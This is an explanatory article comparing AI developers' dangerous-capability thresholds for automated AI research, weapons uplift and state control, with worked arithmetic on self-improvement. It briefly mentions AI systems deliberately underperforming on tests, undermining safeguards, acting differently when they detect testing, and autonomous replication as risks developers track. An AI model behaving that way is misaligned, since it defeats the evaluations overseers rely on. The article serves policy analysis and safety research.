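# Dangerous AI capability thresholds: self-improvement, weapons of mass destruction and state control

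## What is a dangerous capability threshold?

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI system is considered able to contribute to severe harm and its developer should strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards are measures to prevent that harm. For example, the system refuses certain requests, and the company monitors its use, limits access and protects the model's files from theft. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counts an ability as dangerous if it could meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, whether the system helps someone or acts on its own.

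Three abilities matter most here. AI systems might take over the work of the scientists and engineers who build AI, and so speed up the development of their successors. They might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. And they might let a government, or a small group that wants to become one, control a population without the many thousands of willing helpers this used to require. Developers have written thresholds for automated AI research and for weapons, but the major frameworks have none for control of a population.

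The texts can change quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an equivalent rulebook, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version that year and the ninth since September 2023. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun revising the framework after a model called Astra came near one of its cybersecurity thresholds. In late October, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still relied on the April 2025 wording.

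### Ability, risk, harm, use and computing power

People use "threshold" to mean several different things, which are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same case. Suppose a man with an undergraduate science degree and no experience handling pathogens wants to make and release a known disease agent, and asks a chatbot for help.

A capability threshold concerns whether a chatbot, using its full abilities and refusing nothing, could give a malicious user enough help to succeed where they would otherwise fail. Testers can at least begin to answer that question before anyone releases the model.

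A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm, for example a one-in-a-million chance per year that someone uses the chatbot to kill a thousand people. Aviation regulators work this way, with limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, they can do so because they have failure data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither. (The Forum is an industry body; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among its members.)

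A harm threshold specifies only how much damage counts. For example, it might include an outbreak that kills a thousand people but not one that kills ten. It doesn't specify how likely the outbreak is or whether a chatbot contributed to it. In its policy, Meta first names the harmful outcomes it wants to prevent, then describes scenarios that would lead to them and asks whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

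A usage threshold depends on how people use a system. A chatbot becomes more dangerous if a contract laboratory lets it run equipment unsupervised, even if its capabilities stay the same. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and one of the four entries depends largely on use. It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets, and that have enough autonomy to make damaging sabotage plausible.

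A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This number is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A small model trained on biological data might help and still fall below the threshold, while an enormous model with no useful knowledge of biology would exceed it. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

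Some arithmetic shows how capability, risk and harm fit together. Let N be the number of people who attempt such an attack in a year, p₀ the chance that one of them succeeds with ordinary tools, p₁ the chance with the chatbot's full help, and s the share who get past the safeguards. The chatbot then adds roughly

N × s × (p₁ − p₀)

successful attacks a year. Take invented figures: 20 attempts, p₀ of 0.1%, p₁ of 2%. Without safeguards (s = 1) the chatbot adds 0.38 attacks a year, or one every two and a half years or so. Safeguards that stop nineteen users in twenty cut this to 0.019, about one in fifty years. The capability is identical in the two cases. A capability threshold is a line drawn on p₁ − p₀, a risk threshold is a line drawn on the whole product, and a harm threshold settles which attacks belong in the count. The formula flatters our knowledge, of course. Nobody has a good value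 for N, and N would probably grow once word got round that the attempt had become easier.

That ignorance is the main reason developers have settled on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum calls them a compromise because they are more closely tied to the danger than compute is and easier to measure than risk. A model can cross a threshold without anybody having shown that an attack is likely, so most policies add a further judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a sequence in which the developer first asks whether the model has the ability and, if it does, whether the safeguards are good enough to release it or continue training it.

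### Uplift, baseline and propensity

The difference p₁ − p₀ is called uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without it. The tools they have without it are the baseline. A claim of uplift means little unless the reader knows the baseline, and developers have chosen different ones.

Some AI companies measure a model's dangerous capabilities against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its help with AI research to what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those from 2023. Other companies use baselines that change as new tools are released. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft compares a model with whatever is available now, including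 models that anyone can download, and Meta asks whether a model enables something that existing tools, including other companies' models, do not.

The argument for a moving baseline is that withholding a model protects nobody if our graduate can get the same help from a free one. But suppose that ten models appear in succession and each raises his chance of success by 0.2 percentage points over the one before. Together they raise it from 0.1% to 2.1%, and a company that compared each model only with its predecessor would never notice that a threshold had been crossed. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline catches it, though it also holds a careful company to a standard that its rivals may ignore.

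OpenAI uses both a fixed baseline and a comparison with competitors. The 2021 baseline decides whether a model has the ability, but the company may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable model without comparable protection. In that case, it must confirm that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and still protect its model better than the competitor does. I find the fixed baseline more informative about what a model can do, which is a separate question from what a company should do about it given its rivals.

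A system's abilities also differ from its tendencies, which researchers call propensities. A chatbot that refuses the graduate every time may still be over the capability threshold, because a clever prompt might get round the refusal and a thief who copied the model could train it away. Testers therefore try to get the best performance they can from a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. It also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because the company could not rule that out.

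Propensity matters more where the system itself might cause the harm. OpenAI keeps a watch list of dangers it does not yet understand well enough to set thresholds for, which it calls "Research Categories". It defines two of them, deliberately underperforming on tests and working to undermine safeguards, by "ability and propensity" together. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the system can tell that it is being tested, and Anthropic's policy acknowledges that this is possible.

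### Where the idea came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2023) shaped much of the current idea of a dangerous capability threshold. It proposed that developers test models both for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully, and base decisions about training and release on the results. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including weapons acquisition, AI development and "political strategy", the skill of gaining and exercising political influence.

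In the same year, the testing organisation METR introduced the idea of policies that use such tests. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies and to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The text let each company choose whether to define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk or deployment context, which partly explains why the definitions now vary.

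Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) uses the term "tripwire capability" for an ability whose appearance should trigger protections that people have agreed on beforehand. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must have made that help very hard to extract. This is useful because people who disagree about whether the ability will arrive in two years or twenty can still agree on what to do when it does.

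METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and that nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

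### How large a harm?

All these texts concern catastrophes, but of very different sizes. California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set its threshold at 100 people, but its amended text follows California's. OpenAI uses two definitions. Its document for regulators sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion, while its own framework reserves "severe harm" for something far larger.

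Researchers who study the end of civilisation use even higher thresholds. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Ćirković counted 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as a global catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and they set no exact threshold in between. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The last column of the table below compares each number of people with California's threshold of 50.

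| Definition | People | Money | Multiple of 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 1 |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 1 |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 20 to 200 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, global catastrophe | 10 million dead clearly qualifies | $10 trillion clearly qualifies | 200,000 |
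| Ord, existential catastrophe | About 8 billion, in the case of extinction | None given | 160 million |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | None given; significant effects that can spread at scale | None given | – |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | None given; existential threats or destabilised global systems | None given | – |

Human extinction is a little over eight orders of magnitude larger than the harm at the top of the table. OpenAI's severe harm is one to two orders above the statutes' minimums and three to four below Bostrom and Ćirković's clear case of a global catastrophe. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition and a hundred times California's minimum, but its death toll alone would not make it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's. So when a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, readers need to check which harm the threshold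 refers to. The harms can vary widely even within one framework. For its higher biological threshold, OpenAI has in mind an agent that could cause millions of deaths.

For novel weapons, Anthropic's definition specifies consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of that pandemic, which is on the scale that Bostrom and Ćirković call a global catastrophe.

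A death count does not capture every harm, though. Ord's category includes a world in which everyone survives under a tyranny that can never be overthrown, and that world might score zero in the second column. The "single incident" in California's law also fits an explosion or an epidemic better than it fits repression carried out case by case over many years.

### Who lists what

OpenAI closely tracks a capability if it meets five conditions: there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, the capability can be measured, the threat is large enough, the harm would be new compared with what older tools allowed, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Other companies have used similar reasoning to reach similar lists of capabilities to track. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, eleven name biological or other CBRN weapons, six name automated AI research, and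 none names state control.

No Chinese company is among the twelve. The closest Chinese counterpart is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It covers mostly the same topics. The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI follow METR's comparison of December 2025, and some of those companies may have revised their policies since.

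| Developer or government | Automated AI research | Weapons | Cyberattack | State control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Chemical, biological | No separate entry | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Chemical, biological; nuclear and radiological on the watch list | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | CBRN | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes, under "advanced autonomy" | CBRN | Yes | No |
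| Amazon | Yes | CBRN | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Chemical, biological | Yes | No |
| xAI | No separate entry; lists loss of control | CBRN | Yes | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yes | Chemical, biological | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No separate entry; lists loss of control | CBRN | Yes | No |
| California, SB 53 | No separate entry; lists evading control | CBRN | Yes | No |

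A few entries come close to the missing column. Google DeepMind and the EU list harmful manipulation, and OpenAI writes in its document for regulators that the term includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. That description fits an outsider attacking a political system better than a government that already runs one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power, and the company recommends that developers at that point should be able to restrain malicious insiders, including the chief executive. This would make it harder for a small group to seize power with a company's own models, but it would not stop a government from buying an ordinary model and using it on its citizens.

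OpenAI is concerned about the subject despite the omission. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company propose a starting point for shared safety standards and argue for preserving individual freedom and preventing a concentration of power. But a threshold has to be more specific. It requires an ability that testers can look for in a model and a level at which that ability becomes dangerous.

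## What counts as AI that can improve itself?

AI companies worry more about a self-improvement loop that runs through a whole organisation than about a program that rewrites its own code. In this loop, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and choose the next ones. The company uses the results to train a better system, which does the same work faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. OpenAI fears that new abilities and the dangers they bring would then appear faster than its staff could find and deal with them. People disagree about whether the loop would speed up uncontrollably, but a company that wants to be ready has to decide beforehand what would count as the start of the loop.

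### What each company requires

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI defines by either of two signs. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent, presumably a system that works on its own and outperforms the best human scientists. The second is that AI produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks, which implies a normal time of about twenty weeks.

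Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a single threshold for self-improvement, which can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. For this to count, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. A doubling that comes from hiring or buying more chips doesn't count.

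The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. The acceleration level applies once Google has used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation level applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. Of the three companies, Google most clearly requires full automation. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level also begins with the words "fully automated", but OpenAI would accept a fivefold speed-up as proof even if people still did part of the work.

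| Test | What has to be true | What it measures | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Productivity | Leading |
| OpenAI, Critical: agent | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists | Substitution for workers | Leading |
| OpenAI, Critical: speed | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Speed of progress | Lagging |
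| Anthropic, staff test | Models could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost | Substitution for workers | Leading |
| Anthropic, speed test | Progress runs at double the rate, plausibly because of AI | Speed of progress | Lagging if observed, leading if expected |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Google's use of AI has made progress substantially faster than before | Speed of progress | Lagging |
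| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Substitution for workers | Leading |

Small differences in wording can decide whether a company has crossed its line. Suppose a researcher costs a company $1 million a year and an AI system that does the same job costs $3 million (both figures are invented). At that price, the system could still meet Anthropic's staff test but probably not Google DeepMind's automation level. OpenAI doesn't mention price. There is a good reason to count expensive systems, because able AI researchers are scarce and a company in a hurry might pay triple for a thousand more of them. A system that costs too much this year may also be cheap the next.

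Anthropic's threshold covers more work, though, because the model must be able to replace its entire research staff, whereas Google DeepMind's requires a model that can replace any team. A model that could replace any one team might still be unable to coordinate all of them, since someone has to divide the computing power between them and decide which projects to drop. The same model could meet either company's threshold first, depending on whether price or coordination turns out to be the harder problem.

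All three companies also require that AI be the cause of a speed-up, but they require different degrees of proof. OpenAI's model must be "causing" the improvement, and Google DeepMind writes of acceleration "resulting" from the model's use. Anthropic requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible. That is much easier to show, so Anthropic's speed test is more likely to be triggered by mistake, but less likely to remain untriggered while researchers argue about causes.

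### Workers, productivity and speed

Replacing researchers, making them more productive and speeding up progress are different things. In a hypothetical project, a team spends ten days thinking and writing code, then twenty days waiting for its experiments to finish on a fixed number of chips. If an AI assistant doubles the speed of the people, the project takes 5 + 20 = 25 days instead of 30, so progress is only 1.2 times as fast. If AI replaced the people and did their part instantly, the project would still take twenty days, and progress would be 1.5 times as fast. With these numbers, a company could pass Anthropic's staff test and still fail its speed test. The example leaves out that AI might also design better experiments and so need fewer of them. But Anthropic makes the same general point in a footnote, which says that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the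 rate of progress.

Conversely, the pace of progress might double because every researcher directs a hundred mediocre AI assistants, even if no assistant could do a researcher's whole job. So it makes sense that Anthropic and OpenAI let AI meet their thresholds either by being able to replace researchers or by speeding up progress enough.

The tests of substitution are leading indicators, because a model could have the ability before it has affected the pace of research. OpenAI itself calls its two Critical signs "leading" and "lagging", and the other entries in the table follow from the definitions. High is harder to classify. It describes an effect that researchers already feel in their daily work, so it lags behind their productivity. But it also leads the outcome that most worries OpenAI, which uses it as an early sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate".

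Lagging indicators have the advantage of measuring something that has already happened, and Google DeepMind relies on this when it assesses its two levels. For weapons capabilities, testers have to worry that an outsider will try harder than they did and get more out of a model. Google DeepMind doesn't expect any outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside formal tests. It also expects acceleration to come more from several models built into the company's ways of working than from any single model. The acceleration level is therefore partly a usage threshold, since the same model might speed up one company's research and do little for another that hadn't reorganised its work around it.

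### What a doubled rate would mean

Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its rate makes a bigger difference than it sounds. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 3 × 3 = 9-fold gain in effective scale. Effective scale is roughly the computing power that the old algorithms would need to match the new system. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years of progress. The gains multiply, so the total is 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold. In general, if a normal year brings a G-fold gain, a year at k times the normal rate brings a gain of G to the power k.

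On the same baseline, OpenAI's fivefold rate gives a factor of 9⁵ = 59,049 in a year. OpenAI hasn't adopted this baseline, and its own definition refers to generations of models, so the figure is useful only for comparing the two companies' multiples on one scale.

| Rate of progress | Gain in six months | Gain in one year | Time for a 9-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 9-fold | 12 months |
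| Double (Anthropic) | 9-fold | 81-fold | 6 months |
| Fivefold (OpenAI) | 243-fold | 59,049-fold | 2.4 months |

These are gains in the inputs to a model. A 59,049-fold gain in effective scale would not make a model 59,049 times as capable, and nobody has a good unit for measuring how much more capable it would be.

Doubling the rate of progress in this example is harder than it sounds, because automated research can improve algorithms quickly but factories and power stations take years to build. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for the total gain to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). For the total to reach 59,049-fold, they would have to become 19,683 times as efficient, which is nine normal years of progress. So if AI can speed up only the algorithms, Anthropic's doubling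 requires algorithmic progress at three times the normal rate, and OpenAI's fivefold rate requires nine times. AI could also increase computing power by raising money for more chips or designing better ones, but much of that would take longer than several months.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly an AI system's ability to survive on its own, copy itself and gather the resources to keep running. In October 2024 the company demoted the threshold to a checkpoint, which prompts closer testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explains in the changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that replication, at the levels it first considered, didn't justify the stronger safeguards.

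In the same revision, the company added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. It said such systems could bring rapid and unpredictable advances that outpace its ability to test for new dangers. It also said they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

OpenAI made a similar change. Its older category, "Model Autonomy", grouped self-improvement with replication and the ability to carry out long plans unsupervised. In April 2025, OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because it considered rapid, hard-to-track acceleration a distinct danger that needs different tests. It moved the other two abilities to its watch list.

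Anthropic had split its research threshold into two levels a month earlier. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

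Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and version 3.0 had only one level for automated research. Anthropic would consider that level reached once a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI progress as a whole goes twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. The second is much easier to reach, as the project with the waiting experiments shows.

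In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic settled on overall progress, introduced the 81-fold example, added the staff test and changed the baseline. It would now compare the pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI contributed nothing significant to AI research, rather than with the pace from 2018 to 2024. In its public log, the company called this a clearer definition that didn't significantly change the substance. That understates the change, because the two baselines can give opposite answers. Anthropic changed the baseline again in July for this reason.

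### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

Suppose a normal year used to bring a 9-fold gain, but good ideas have become harder to find and chips harder to buy. Without AI's help, the gain would fall to 3-fold. AI systems that do research bring it back to 9-fold. Has AI doubled the rate of progress?

By the April wording it has, because 3 × 3 = 9, so the developer makes two years' worth of unaided progress in one. Yet its models are improving exactly as fast as they always did. Let G be the actual gain in a year, G₀ the gain that the company would expect without significant help from AI, and H the yearly gain at the fastest pace it kept up before AI contributed much. The April version required

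G ≥ G₀²

and the July version, 3.4, requires

G ≥ G₀² and G ≥ H².

In the example, G is 9, G₀ is 3 and H is 9. G passes the comparison with G₀, since 9 ≥ 9, but fails the comparison with H, since 9 is far below 81. Anthropic measures H over at least three generations of models, which should stop a single unusually good release from setting the record.

The company's reason is that the threshold should catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". If AI's growing contribution only offsets a slowdown that has other causes, the two might continue to offset each other, and steady progress would be a better forecast than an explosion. The July version is also stricter in requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

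I think the exclusion is right for a threshold meant to detect a runaway loop, but it has drawbacks. In the example, AI already supplies half of the year's progress. If the slowdown stopped getting worse while AI's contribution kept growing, the pace would begin to climb. Until then, the company would have had no reason under the speed test to say the threshold had been met. Even at a steady pace, the human staff might also lose track of research they no longer do themselves. That wouldn't meet the staff test, because the test requires AI to be able to replace everyone.

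The new comparison is at least easier to check. Nobody can observe G₀, the progress a company with AI researchers would have made without them, but H can be estimated from the company's own records. An outsider with access to those records could tell if actual progress was below H² without settling what would have happened otherwise.

That merit disappears when the company relies on the word "expect". Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A forecast gives earlier warning than a record, but an outsider can't check it in the same way. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and suggests in the policy that earlier or more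 easily measured thresholds might be sensible. The entry-level threshold of 2025 was an earlier one, but by February 2026 it was no longer easy to measure.

### The case against OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's definition of Critical has stayed the same since April 2025. In May 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, criticized it in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The contributor's main complaints are that the level triggers too late, that nobody can measure it and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it.

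The critic argues that the superhuman agent threshold comes too late, because a model that already outdoes the best human researchers leaves no time to act, and so considers only the fivefold speed-up. The critic takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress jumps straight from its normal rate to five times that rate and stays there. The critic concludes that about three years' worth of normal progress would occur before the threshold was triggered.

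The critic's own assumptions give less than three years of progress. Half a year at five times the normal rate is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 years of progress. Three years of progress would take a little over seven months. Half a year of the 2.5 would have happened anyway, so the gain is two years. If OpenAI meant three months by "several", the total progress would be only 1.25 years.

But this total is too low because it assumes a sudden jump. A real acceleration would probably build up, and progress during the build-up counts too. If the rate rose evenly from normal to fivefold over six months, it would average threefold and add 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 years. Six months at the full rate would then bring the total to four years. Three years is a reasonable guess, but the answer depends mostly on how long "several months" is and how steeply the rate climbs, and OpenAI specifies neither. Even the lowest figure,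 2.5 years, is a lot of progress to wait through. In Anthropic's units, it is a 243-fold gain in effective scale, compared with 3-fold for an ordinary half-year.

The objection is weaker if the superhuman agent comes first. OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two signs, so a model that was such an agent would count as Critical without months of fast progress first. The critic may be right that this is still too late, but it would not be three years too late. The definition works worst if OpenAI reaches a fivefold rate of progress with large numbers of AI workers, none of them superhuman, because the speed-up would then have to last before the models counted as Critical. OpenAI could still treat them as Critical as a precaution, but the definition doesn't require it to.

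The stronger complaint is that the threshold is hard to measure. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation of improvement, but doesn't define the term or explain how to tell whether a new step is equal to an old one. At the fivefold rate, one such step would take four weeks, so there would be about three steps in three months and six or seven in six months. Testers would have to judge from those few models whether each step was as large as the original, and the older tests might already be too easy to show a difference. OpenAI also doesn't name a test for the superhuman agent or say which humans it must beat.

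The critic also notes that researchers have only a rough idea of the normal rate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed in the main phase of training every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence interval), so the fastest plausible rate is about three times the slowest. Gains from later training, which teaches models to reason and use tools, are even harder to measure. The critic writes that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the uncertainty.

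This argument partly works against the critic's preference for an earlier trigger. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* praises Anthropic for choosing a twofold rate over a fivefold one. If the uncertainty spans a factor of three, a fivefold change would stand out from it, but a twofold change might not. The comparison is rough, because a company that used the same method every year could notice a change in pace without knowing the true pace. Still, an earlier trigger requires detecting a smaller effect, so the problem is greater for Anthropic's threshold than for OpenAI's.

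The critic would have independent evaluators decide. Outside organisations tested the biological and cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the critic notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the model's system card without an outside tester. Instead of the speed-up, the critic proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon passes two months. METR defines this horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A good researcher needs about two months, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference accepts.

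I prefer this to "a superhuman research-scientist agent" because it at least specifies a quantity and a level. It would also be a leading indicator, since a model could manage two-month tasks before anyone had used it to speed up a company's research. But testers would need tasks that long and good estimates of how long skilled people take to do them, which would be slow and expensive to obtain. Success on such tasks also wouldn't show how much of a company's research depends on waiting for experiments.

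On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards that would base capability limits on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. The missing gains matter for the Critical level because OpenAI's one example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3. Both are reasoning models, so perplexity might barely register the improvement between them.

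## Would automated AI research lead to runaway progress?

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good also thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, notes that many people have questioned the argument.

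Automated AI research would not necessarily lead to runaway progress. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the next improvement may be much harder to make. Progress speeds up only if the machines get better faster than the problems get harder.

### A loop without new chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied a modern version of Good's argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They suppose that AI systems can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips then stops growing, so only software can improve. Software here means everything except the hardware: the design of the models, the training methods, the data and the tools built around a model.

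If automated researchers halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips or train more capable ones. Either way, its research staff becomes stronger and finds the next improvement sooner. No step in this loop has to wait for a new factory or power station, so it could run much faster than one that depended on better chips.

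The number of automated researchers could be huge from the start, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. By the usual rule for sizing models, a training run 100 times as large produces a model that takes about 10 times as much computing power to run, so 100 times as many chips can run about 10 times as many copies. But the first automated researchers might work slowly. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

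### Does each doubling take more time or less?

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research effort that anyone has put in so far. The model assumes that

S is proportional to R^r.

The number r is how many times software doubles when total effort doubles once. It accounts for researchers' tendency to find the easy ideas first. The model also assumes that the effort added each month is proportional to S, since AI systems do all the research.

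To double S, the researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r). The following doubling multiplies R by the same factor again, but from a higher starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. Meanwhile the staff has become twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before.

With r = 1.2, the factor is about 0.89, so progress speeds up. With r = 0.7, it is about 1.35, so progress slows down. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table starts from a doubling time of two months because Forethought roughly estimates "a month or two" just after full automation, compared with about six months in 2025.

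| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 months | 1.3 months | 3 weeks | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 2 months | 6.6 months | 29 months | 9 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, but a workforce twice as large does it, so it takes less time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as improvements require more and more work. So the well-documented decline in research productivity across many industries doesn't settle whether automated AI research would lead to runaway progress.

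The bottom row also carries risk. The first four doublings take 13 months, compared with two years at the 2025 pace. Forethought expects that even a loop that soon slows down might bring about a year of rapid gains, when the systems could already do all of AI research.

### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Over the past few decades, for example, the typical computer science algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, though Forethought treats this figure with particular caution.

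Forethought's best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4. The measured gains in efficiency leave out new abilities and improvements that multiply one another. Including the first might double the estimate, and including the second might double it again. But all the measured gains came while computing power was growing quickly, which may explain some of them. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes the dividing line of 1.

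In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden treat r as one of several uncertain quantities, including the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of what software can achieve, and how much additional researchers contribute when working in parallel. The limits matter because r can't stay above 1 forever. With fixed hardware, there must be some best possible software, and r falls towards zero as researchers approach it. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of human researchers.

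*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate that counts both people and the chips used for experiments as research effort. Effort measured this way roughly triples each year, and so does the efficiency of algorithms, according to the estimate the paper uses. This puts r at about 1, the threshold for runaway progress.

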